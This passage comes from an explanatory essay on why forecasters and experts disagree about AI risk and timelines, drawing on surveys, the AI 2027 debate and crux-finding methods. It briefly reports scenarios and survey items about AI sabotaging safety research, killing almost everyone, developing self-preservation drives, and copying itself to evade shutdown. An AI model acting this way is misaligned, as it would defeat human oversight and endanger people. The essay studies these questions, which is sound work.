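The third explanation was that the groups had different expectations for the long run, but they agreed more about it than their headline forecasts suggest. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The groups also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause at least one of several terrible outcomes, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or very low human well-being.

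The researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force that determines what happens in the world. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The question leaves some room for interpretation. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether it would count if people chose to defer to AI advisers that served their interests. But the wording alone can't explain a difference of four centuries, and Rosenberg and colleagues don't yet know why the sceptics expect such a long gap between very capable AI and AI that is in charge. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond to warning signs.

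The last explanation was that the two groups differed in their general outlook, not only in their views on AI. The sceptics tended to start from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within decades unlikely. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. These starting points resemble the comparisons of AI to electricity and to a new species. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted evidence of AI systems doing dangerous things.

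The comparison seems to have affected at least one participant's forecast. One of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans appeared.

The two groups, however, differed in much more than the comparisons they used. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters who had proved themselves on short-range questions, where assuming that little will change often works well. Many of the concerned group had connections to effective altruism, a movement where worry about AI is common. With only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, it is impossible to tell whether the forecasts are explained by the participants' starting points, their training or the people around them.

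### Whether sceptics know less

People who worry about AI often suspect that sceptics haven't read the arguments. Field (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Respondents rated how well they knew eight technical terms and how strongly they agreed with nine statements about AI.

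Field found that experts' opinions tended to fall into two groups. Experts who thought future AI systems would be tools without goals of their own were also more likely to think that we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field calls this view "AI as a controllable tool." Experts who thought advanced systems would develop a drive to preserve themselves were also more likely to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Field calls this view "AI as an uncontrollable agent."

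People who knew the vocabulary of AI safety leaned towards the second set. Of those who knew the term *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Only 21% of respondents knew much about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different aims would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. People who knew more about it were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23. This means that one answer can account for about 5% of the variation in the other, a share found by squaring the correlation.

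Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But concern could also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its risks. In a small experiment, Field gave each respondent one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Stuart Russell, Leopold Aschenbrenner and the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Opinions hardly changed, and the passages had similar effects.

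A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the adversarial collaboration provides a stronger one. Its sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists in three further sessions, but they still put the risk at 0.12%. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for their scepticism. However, the researchers had chosen people who had already heard many of the arguments in the earlier tournament and remained unconvinced. More knowledge might well change the minds of experts who have never looked into the subject, and Field's survey suggests there are many.

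Field sent the survey to 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, so people interested in AI safety may be overrepresented. Safety researchers were still only 9% of the sample. Field's averages for them are all consistent with a group of seven, and most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study.

The two worldviews also overlap. 77% of respondents agreed with the "agent" statement that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed with the "tool" statement that such risks are overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Each set of statements also mixes ideas about what AI is with a judgement about how dangerous it is, so the correlation between these answers doesn't show which one people arrived at first.

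### Facts, causes and curves

People may argue differently when they know they are in a study. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, avoided this problem by analysing what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and 2026. They used language models to break 1,943 conclusions into premises and label each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then used the models to pair optimists with pessimists on the same topic, including people who had never met, and look for premises that could not both be true. They called a disagreement a root if settling another one would not resolve it.

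| Topic | Facts | Forecasts | Causes | Values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 19% | 26% | 40% | 11% |
| Jobs | 8% | 48% | 38% | 7% |
| Human relationships | 7% | 11% | 42% | 33% |

The table shows the share of root disagreements of each type, except for a small number about definitions. In each debate, more than a third of the premises were factual, but a much smaller share of the disagreements were about facts. On existential risk and jobs, the guests mostly accepted the same facts about today's AI and disagreed about what would follow from them. The debate over whether AI companions are good for people was a different kind of dispute, partly about what counts as a real relationship.

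Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute over existential risk as design versus emergence. Optimists treat AI as something people design, so its makers can foresee and control what it does. Pessimists treat it as a process that produces abilities and failures nobody planned. In the dispute over jobs, the most common optimistic argument, made by 17 speakers, was that automating routine tasks moves people into better work, as it has before. Some pessimists replied that the old pattern will not repeat because AI, unlike earlier machines, doesn't leave the thinking to people. Both sides accept the same history but disagree about whether AI belongs in the same reference class as earlier machines.

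These percentages depend heavily on the language models' judgement. For 76% of the conclusions, the models had to supply at least one unstated premise. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but this check didn't cover how the models later classified the disagreements. Podcast hosts also choose guests they find interesting, so the guests may hold stronger views than other experts.

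Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, came to a similar conclusion by reading influential books and papers. They contrast "transformationalists", who expect AGI to arrive and remake society, with sceptics who doubt this, and argue that the two camps give different answers to three questions that knowledge of current AI can't settle:

- Is intelligence possible without biology, and would we recognise it?
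- Over what period does it make sense to predict technology?
- Will innovation keep accelerating, continue at a steady rate or stall?

Their best example of people drawing opposite conclusions from the same information is the disagreement between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Modis, who fitted the S-curve to internet use. Much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's research on the growth of complexity. Kurzweil saw exponential growth that would lead to a merger of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve. Kurzweil answered that they disagreed only about how long the curves would take to level off. He may be right, but the whole forecast depends on that timing.

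The question about biology can't explain every dispute, because both sides of the adversarial collaboration thought very capable AI was about 90% likely by 2100, and so few of them can have believed that intelligence requires a living brain. The question about innovation is also less philosophical than Fisher and Severini suggest. Economists can measure whether research has been getting harder, though not whether it will over the next fifty years. Fisher and Severini chose which authors to discuss and didn't count how many experts hold each view, so their three questions are best used as a checklist when reading a forecast.

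### How the question is worded

Some disagreements disappear once both people explain what they are predicting. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, distinguish between the first system with a given ability, its widespread use, and its measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Language models wrote most of the first draft of this RAND review, and researchers directed, checked and revised it.

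The review sorts forecasters into three archetypes. *Scaling maximalists*, such as Dario Amodei, expect today's methods, with more computing power and help from AI in research, to produce AGI by the early 2030s. *Paradigm shift advocates*, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think AGI also needs new methods, which could take from a few years to several decades. *Economic skeptics*, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, doubt that AGI would transform the economy quickly, whenever it arrives.

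Economic skeptics disagree with the others about diffusion rather than technology, so one person can be both a maximalist and an economic skeptic. Amodei himself expects obstacles outside the technology to slow progress in biology. Sarma and colleagues accept that people mix these positions, and they don't estimate how many fit each one. Field's survey provides some evidence on the technical question. Only 27% of respondents agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, and the safety researchers agreed more than the others did.

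The largest effect of wording appears in surveys AI Impacts ran among people who publish research on AI. One question asked when machines would be able to outperform people at every *task*, and another asked the same about every *occupation*. The table gives the years by which the median respondent expected a 50% chance of each, as reported by Sarma and colleagues.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation |
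|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

In the 2023 survey, experts' forecast for when AI could do every occupation was 69 years later than their forecast for when it could do every task. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the two dates should be close together. Sarma and colleagues explain the later dates for occupations partly by the time companies would need to adopt AI, but the survey told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Perhaps respondents took "task" to mean something short, like translating a page, and "occupation" to mean everything a surgeon does. Other changes in wording moved the forecast date by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stayed the same.

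These surveys are now mainly of historical interest. The median date forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023 alone, and the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one when Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026. The lesson about wording still applies, because the 69-year gap between answers to differently worded questions is larger than the gaps between many rival forecasts of AGI.

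But experts also disagree when the question is precise. In a 2025 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether, by 2040, AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous math problems. Sarma and colleagues report that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or higher and another quarter at 30% or lower.

Definitions explain even less of the gap in the adversarial collaboration, where everyone answered the same question and the two groups' medians still differed by a factor of more than 150. When the researchers asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were closer but still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

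### Company, interest and temperament

People also form expectations by listening to those they trust. Both groups in the adversarial collaboration said their forecasts would change considerably if their peers changed their minds by 2030. One concerned participant, whom the researchers call Riley, put the chance of catastrophe at 30% and would have halved it on learning that at least three of five named safety researchers had halved their own estimates. A sceptic called Claire would not have changed her forecast.

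Rosenberg and colleagues think people in Riley's position mostly infer that careful colleagues who have changed their minds must have learned something new. This is sensible, but it makes agreement within a group weaker evidence, just as agreement between forecasting methods is weaker evidence when the methods share assumptions.

Accusations of self-interest are common in this debate and hard to test. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects some AI executives of warning about danger to get regulation that would protect them from competitors. On the podcast, guests from industry were less likely than others to be pessimistic. This could be because money shaped their views or because optimists are more likely to go into the industry. Safety researchers have an interest too, because their work is worth funding only if the risk is real. In Field's survey, respondents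 from industry rejected the idea that safety work wastes time even more firmly than the safety researchers did. This doesn't fit the simplest version of the accusation, but there were only about 14 respondents from industry.

The evidence on temperament is mostly anecdotal. Geoffrey Hinton, who now warns that AI could endanger humanity, has attributed his worry partly to being "mildly depressed". Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the sceptics spent longer on each question and were more likely to meet deadlines, and wondered whether this group was more conscientious. But the sceptics may have met their deadlines because superforecasters are used to tournaments. Some early reviewers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

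### Which comes first

The effects of mental models, company and temperament on forecasts are hard to separate because people who differ in one tend to differ in the others. It is also hard to tell whether a mental model leads to a forecast or the forecast leads to the model. Someone may expect a catastrophe because they think of AI as a new species, or they may have decided for other reasons that AI is dangerous and then used the fate of the gorillas to illustrate it. A survey would find the same correlation between model and forecast in either case.

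The podcast study contains one small sign that experts can form a view first and then choose a comparison to fit it. LeCun, who thinks people exaggerate the risk, compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe by improving it over decades. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control over a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible however long engineers work on it.

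In the language models' analysis, this clash of analogies depends on a more basic disagreement about whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about that, they would have little reason to argue about turbojets. But this is a judgement about the logic of what the two men said, and it doesn't show which opinion either of them formed first. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why people hold their views.

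A better experiment could randomly assign experts to work through a comparison of AI with either electricity or a new species, then ask all of them for the same probabilities. Field's experiment came close, but its passages differed in author, tone and subject as well as in the comparison they used. Its respondents also rated statements instead of giving forecasts. The disputed experiments on crime metaphors give reason to expect a small effect from a short text, so the experts would need to spend hours on the comparison.

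Following the same experts for several years would also help show whether their comparisons change before their forecasts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could be used for this. Its median member expects AI to have an effect by 2040 comparable to that of a "technology of the century". That answer covers only the size of the effect, so researchers would also have to ask members what they think AI is like and how they expect it to work.

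## A worked case: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* came out within two weeks of each other in April 2025, and readers soon treated them as opposites. The first describes AI becoming superintelligent in 2027, while the second forecasts that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did. The two teams have since debated on podcasts, answered each other in writing and published a joint statement. Readers can use this record to separate their real disagreements from their misunderstandings.

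### Why the AI 2027 authors expect a break with the past

In *AI 2027*, an invented American company called OpenBrain uses its own AI systems to do AI research. By early 2026, its software progress is 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone, and by early 2027 the systems have almost automated coding. Recursive self-improvement follows, and within about a year OpenBrain has *superintelligence*, AI that is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. China has stolen one of its models, so OpenBrain leads China by only a few months when its staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research. In one ending, OpenBrain races on, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, the company slows down briefly and people survive, partly through luck.

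The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, defended it in the summer of 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. His best argument is that an intelligence explosion needs only a few AI companies to adopt AI, whereas thousands of factory owners had to reorganise before electricity brought large benefits. These companies face little regulation, know better than anyone how to use AI, and already use it in their own research. Slow adoption by hospitals wouldn't delay them. By the time hospitals had to decide, AI would be far more capable than the AI whose slow adoption Narayanan and Kapoor measured, and it might help remove the remaining obstacles, for example by persuading officials to simplify regulations.

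Alexander also questioned the evidence that learning from the real world must be slow. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out that self-driving cars took two decades. But some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so he thought the delay came from how much data today's AI needs, and would shrink if AI learned to manage with less. One reader objected that teenagers have senses and reflexes that evolved over a very long time, so their few hours of practice may not show what a machine could do.

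Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They thought Alexander's reply was written in good faith but "mostly talks past us", and they declined to answer it point by point because they expected that they would talk past him too.

### A crux for one side only

Alexander called AI's ability to speed up AI research "our key point of disagreement" and was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor had said so little about it. They replied that self-improvement would not remove the obstacles outside AI. Evidence that AI can do research therefore hardly affects their forecast, just as evidence that hospitals are slow to adopt AI hardly affects Alexander's.

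A *conditional forecast*, the probability of one event if another happens, can show this kind of mismatch. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that three people forecast whether AI will transform the economy by 2040. All three give it a 2% chance if nobody automates AI research by 2030.

| Forecaster | Chance that AI research is automated by 2030 | Chance of transformation if it is | Overall chance of transformation |
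|---|---|---|---|
| Expects automated research to change everything | 60% | 50% | 31% |
| Doubts that AI can do the research | 5% | 50% | 4% |
| Doubts that automating research would matter much | 60% | 4% | 3% |

The two doubters have almost the same overall forecast. But if both learned that a company had automated AI research, one would jump from 4% to 50% and the other only from 3% to 4%. Alexander's argument could persuade the first kind of doubter. Narayanan and Kapoor present themselves mainly as the second kind, although they also think the field is nowhere close to recursive self-improvement.

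Narayanan's statements don't quite agree on how little recursive self-improvement matters. After the release of GPT-5, O'Reilly quoted him as saying that recursive self-improvement, if it came, would not be an exception to the usual patterns. In his 2026 keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan defended the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gave recursive self-improvement as an example. On the later wording, it is a crux for him, although he doesn't expect it to arise soon.

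The two sides also used the term "recursive self-improvement" differently. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected a gradual increase in automation rather than "a singular, discontinuous moment when recursive self-improvement is achieved". Alexander agreed that progress would be continuous, but added that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, and nobody would want to ski down it. Denying that there will be a sudden jump doesn't answer a forecast of fast progress, so the two sides needed to discuss how fast progress would be.

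### What limits human ability

The clearest misunderstanding was over Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting elections. Alexander replied that people evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded accurate forecasts of this kind, so there was no reason to think evolution had given them the highest possible skill. Narayanan and Kapoor wondered whether he thought they were claiming that someone from the savanna could predict an election. They use "human ability" to mean what people can do with training, data and tools, including AI.

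Alexander took tools into account. He described how forecasting improved after the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study it in the 1980s and identified the first superforecasters, and again when forecasting websites began combining many people's estimates. He argued that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit of forecasting skill at the level of professional pundits. Narayanan and Kapoor were puzzled that he offered this history as a refutation, because they also think people get better as their tools improve. Their question was whether AI would leave people behind, while Alexander was asking how high skill can go.

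The disagreement is smaller once the terms are clear. Both sides accept that some forecasting error is unavoidable because events depend partly on chance. Narayanan and Kapoor think trained human teams are already close to the minimum possible error, since forecasting, unlike chess, gains little from huge amounts of calculation. Alexander sees no reason to think the minimum is that close to human performance, but he grants that they chose a good example and admits in a footnote that they could be right about it. The two sides still disagree about how many important tasks are like forecasting rather than chess.

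Anyone testing the prediction would also have to specify which tools the team may use. The original prediction mentions "simple automated tools", but the reply says that advances in AI could improve both sides of the comparison. If the team can consult the AI it is competing against, the AI will rarely win by much, however good it gets.

### Asking for a date

Alexander complained that he and his colleagues could not get Narayanan and Kapoor to give a probability of transformative AI by any date, so he tried to work one out from one of their analogies. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that people at the start of the first Industrial Revolution could not usefully have predicted electricity or computers. Alexander noted that electricity came 50 to 100 years after industrialisation and guessed that they expected a similar wait. He clearly labelled this as a guess, but he had used an analogy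 about how far ahead people can see to estimate how long transformative AI would take.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the world in 2027 to look much as it did in 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they decline to describe it. They think such scenarios make sense only to people who hold the view behind *AI 2027*, because in their own view the future depends on choices that people and institutions have yet to make. Their best evidence is Kokotajlo's own record. They found the technical predictions in his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like* "eerily accurate", but thought most of those about society pointed in the wrong direction, and he conceded this.

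Lifland defended detailed scenarios in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026). He argued that a detailed forecast gives other people something specific to correct, even though it is less likely to be true than a vague one. The team knew that many of the details were unlikely. For example, he recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the AI having the particular goals it has in the story.

He also explained why a realistic scenario can't simply choose the most likely event each month. Suppose something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The most likely outcome is always that it doesn't happen, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is

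1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%

A story that always picks the likeliest next step is therefore much too uneventful. But the detail led many readers to fix on the year in the title, and some were annoyed to learn that it was not the authors' median forecast. Lifland had hoped for good rival scenarios and was disappointed by how few appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor have good reason to refuse to tell a story about 2045, but less reason to refuse to give a probability, which doesn't require describing the world. They do make dated predictions when the question suits them. In the joint statement, they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least the next 50 years, much further ahead than any prediction in *AI 2027*.

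### What the joint statement settled

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the two groups together and wrote the first draft of the statement, which Asterisk published in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It defines *strong AGI* as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and do virtually everything they can, faster and more cheaply. Both groups agreed that AI would be a normal technology before strong AGI, and that it would no longer be one if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

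The second agreement follows largely from the definition. When an ordinary machine takes over a task, people can move to another one, but strong AGI is by definition at least as good as people at switching to new tasks. The definition is still useful because it shows that the two sides need to argue about how and when strong AGI could be developed. *AI 2027* holds that companies will more likely than not build it within a decade. Its authors' median dates at the time were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone will develop strong AGI in a laboratory by scaling up language models. They expect it to require long experience of the real world, which would limit the speed of progress.

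The statement came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025 at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini looked for predictions about the next few years that they strongly disagreed about, and were surprised to find none. All the signatories thought AI might match human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None would have been very surprised if AI still could not reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

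Some of this agreement reflects shared knowledge. Both sides expect that when AI automates one part of research, the remaining parts will slow the whole, so overall progress will speed up only moderately at first. That is a substantive claim about causes, and readers who knew only the two titles might not have expected the *AI 2027* side to accept it. In a footnote, however, that side adds that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI arrives.

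But much of the agreement comes from loose wording. People with very different probabilities can all call something "possible" or say they would not be "that surprised" by it. For example, everyone agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but someone could agree to that whether they thought the chance of it arriving before then was 1% or 40%.

The first person gives a 60% probability that 2029 will begin without strong AGI, and the second gives 99%. That result would favour the second person's view by only 0.99/0.60, or about 1.7 to 1, while the arrival of strong AGI by then would favour the first person's view by 40 to 1. Both think the less informative result is more likely, so they may well still disagree in 2029. The adversarial collaboration on AI risk had a similar difficulty, since even its best near-term question would have closed little of the gap. The workshop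 therefore shows that its questions could not separate the two views, not that the two people agree about how AI progress works.

The statement does record one disagreement about evidence that matters now. *AI 2027* treats some benchmarks, including RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, as partial evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system can do very well on such tests without being close to doing the job.

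### What each side has done since

Narayanan and Kapoor helped design a test that is more like the job. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave an AI agent the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was whether a language model's personality can be divided into traits and controlled by adjusting the model's internal numbers. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data has become less accurate because the data have changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running its underlying model, and further computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's attempt as if reviewing it for the conference.

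The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, with little human help. But the papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas similar to the authors' own but soon dropped them after tests on small or artificial data sets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The AI reviewers they consulted noticed many of the problems the human experts later raised, but the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent used up its budget in just over two days but failed in similar ways.

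Before the experiment, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance that a paper would earn at least a "weak accept". Their median estimate was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. The collaborators were too pessimistic about the engineering, since 9 of the 11 who answered that question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence. Better models than these two are already available, so the result describes AI in mid-2026 and may not hold for long.

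Each side can fit the result into its own view. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will automate coding first, and the agents coded well. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that progress on tasks with checkable answers will not be enough for explosive growth, although they say it is unclear whether open-ended research is essential to recursive self-improvement. The overall speedup depends heavily on how much of AI research is open-ended. If AI makes only the rest a hundred times faster, research as a whole would go roughly twice as fast if half the work is open-ended, and nearly seventeen times as fast if 5% is.

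Evidence published in November 2026 is more favourable to *AI 2027*. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI assistance caused 80% of the acceleration. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been 1.2 times its old speed, so the help multiplied its speed by about 1.7. METR stressed that the estimate is very uncertain. Anthropic commissioned the report and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't check it properly. People who doubt that benchmarks measure useful progress will also doubt that the estimate shows much about research.

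The AI Futures Project has revised its *AI 2027* forecasts in both directions. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the project revised its model to include the time needed to train a new system before better software can have its full effect, which makes a very fast intelligence explosion less likely. Lifland's median gap between the automated coder and superintelligence is two years, but he gives about a 20% chance that the gap will exceed ten years. These estimates leave considerable room for bottlenecks of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise.

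Narayanan wrote in a 2026 note that automating tasks is different from automating a whole process, and that neither amounts to faster progress or recursive self-improvement. He expects people to remain essential for the work between tasks, which is hard to specify. But he also warned that human control could break down under "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop with no people in it, and suggested that governments regulate it.

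### Checking whether people are talking past each other

The same problems can arise in any dispute about AI. Three checks help to find them:

1. **Do they use the same word with different meanings?** Ask each person for an example that would count and one that would not. Alexander cited a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a survey in which most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing notes, and only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. Before arguing about how fast AI is spreading, they would need to agree on what counts as use.
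2. **Do they have different cruxes?** Ask each person what they would forecast if the other's main claim were true. If the answer is the same as before, more evidence for that claim will not help, and they should look for another question.
3. **Do they have different standards of evidence?** Choose a test and ask each person, before anyone runs it, what they would conclude from each possible result. For the research agents, that would have meant asking Narayanan and Kapoor what they would conclude from two accepted papers, and the *AI 2027* authors what they would conclude from two rejections. Kapoor and Narayanan have said they would like people who disagree with them to join the core team for later evaluations, which would make it easier to ask these questions in time.

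## Turning a disagreement into questions that events can answer

Asking two people in advance what they would conclude from a result works only if the result matters to both of them. In the 2010s, the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation in California, developed a technique called *double crux* to look for such a result. Each person asks what would change their own mind, instead of looking for flaws in what the other believes. A double crux is a claim they disagree about, where whoever turns out to be wrong would also change their mind about the original question. If they can't check the claim, they repeat the search with that claim as the new question. The evidence that the technique helps comes mostly from people who teach it, but trying it takes only a conversation.

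### From a crux to a question

Two people who disagree about whether AI will do all of a software engineer's work by the end of 2028 might agree that the answer depends on whether companies will let AI work unchecked. Events can't settle that question as worded, because "companies" and "unchecked" are vague. The two could instead ask whether, by December 31, 2028, at least one of the ten largest American software companies will have publicly confirmed that it routinely sells software whose code no employee has read. They should also name someone they both trust to decide doubtful cases.

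A good resolution rule also allows for missing data. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a page on a prediction market, quotes a question from the Forecasting Research Institute that will be resolved using a future round of a St. Louis Fed study or, if necessary, a similar study that a panel chooses. Experts predicted in 2025 that generative AI would assist 8% of American work hours in 2027 and 18% in 2030. The rule is clear, but the question would be a poor crux for people who compare AI to electricity, because they can accept that workers will use AI widely long before firms reorganise around it.

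Once they have a question, each person gives three probabilities: that the event will happen, that the larger outcome will follow if it does, and that the outcome will follow if it doesn't. These must fit the person's overall forecast:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U if C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U if not C)

Here U is the larger outcome, such as an existential catastrophe, and C is the crux. People's forecasts are often inconsistent at first. In *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, Hickman and Agrawal describe someone whose initial forecast is 10% but whose answers about a related event imply 13%. They consider the mismatch useful because it shows that thinking about the event has changed the person's view.

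The forecasters also need to agree on what "if" means. Suppose a government passes strict AI laws by 2030. The laws might reduce the risk, but politicians might have passed them because AI had become alarming. Someone who gives a higher risk if the laws pass may therefore still think the laws are a good idea. Rosenberg and colleagues, who ran the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, believe most of their participants treated each event as a sign of what else had happened.

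### How much an answer would change someone's mind

The cruxes in this table come from Rosenberg and colleagues' report. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that was about as informative to them as these. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

| | Concerned forecaster | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe by 2100 | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 20% | 20% |
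| Risk if it happens | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| Expected shift | 7.5 points | 0.95 points |
| Share of the most they could learn | 5% | 9% |

The expected shift is the average distance the forecast would move. For the concerned forecaster, it would fall by 18.8 points if the event happened and rise by 4.7 points if it didn't:

0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 ≈ 7.5 points

For the sceptic, the same calculation is 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.95 points. This makes the sceptic's crux look eight times weaker. But if the event happened, the sceptic's forecast would more than triple, from 1% to 3.37%.

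The institute therefore measures *value of information* on a logarithmic scale. If p is the forecast now and q the forecast after an answer, that answer is worth

q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p))

The value of the question is the average over both answers, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each is. To compare people with very different forecasts, the institute divides this by the value of learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. The last row of the table shows that the sceptic's crux is the better of the two by this measure.

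A question has no value to someone whose forecast would be the same whatever the answer. A sceptic whom the researchers call Eve put the risk at 3%. She thought it 15% likely that AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and that a breach would kill or injure at least a hundred people. Her forecast would still be 3% if both happened, according to the project's data in Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*.

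An important event can also have a low value because it is unlikely. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, but thought this had only about a 0.2% chance. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events "red flags". They are worth watching for even though a forecaster expects to learn little by waiting for them.

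### Why an informative question may not bring people together

Suppose the two forecasters in the table had the same event in mind. If it happened, they would be only 2.8 points apart. If it didn't, they would be 29.3 points apart. The average is

0.2 × 2.8 + 0.8 × 29.3 ≈ 24 points

which is the gap they started with. This is no coincidence. People whose forecasts are consistent can't expect new evidence to move them in one direction on average, because they would already have moved. If two people also agree on how likely the event is, the average gap between them cannot shrink. On a logarithmic scale like the institute's, these two would disagree about 30% more on average, even though each would have learned something.

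*Value of discrimination* measures how much less two people would disagree, on average, once they knew the answer to a question. A question scores well when they agree on what the event would mean but disagree on whether it will happen. In an imaginary example from Rosenberg and colleagues, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI caused an economic explosion by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. Alice gives the explosion a 1% chance, and Bob gives it 44%. By 2030 they will almost agree about the risk of extinction, whether or not the explosion happens.

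The best shared crux in the real study was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and evade shutdown. It was nothing like the example above. Here are the forecasts of the pair behind the institute's headline figure, a sceptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
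| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if evaluators find it | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A positive finding would widen the gap between Yael's and Blake's estimates. The institute combined their probabilities of such a finding into a single figure of about 22%, which makes the average gap afterwards about 21.7 points, or 4.6% smaller than before. On the institute's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%. The reduction is small on both measures because neither of them thinks the answer would settle much. Yael would still put the risk at almost one in five if years passed without a positive finding, and Blake's estimate would barely change if there were one.

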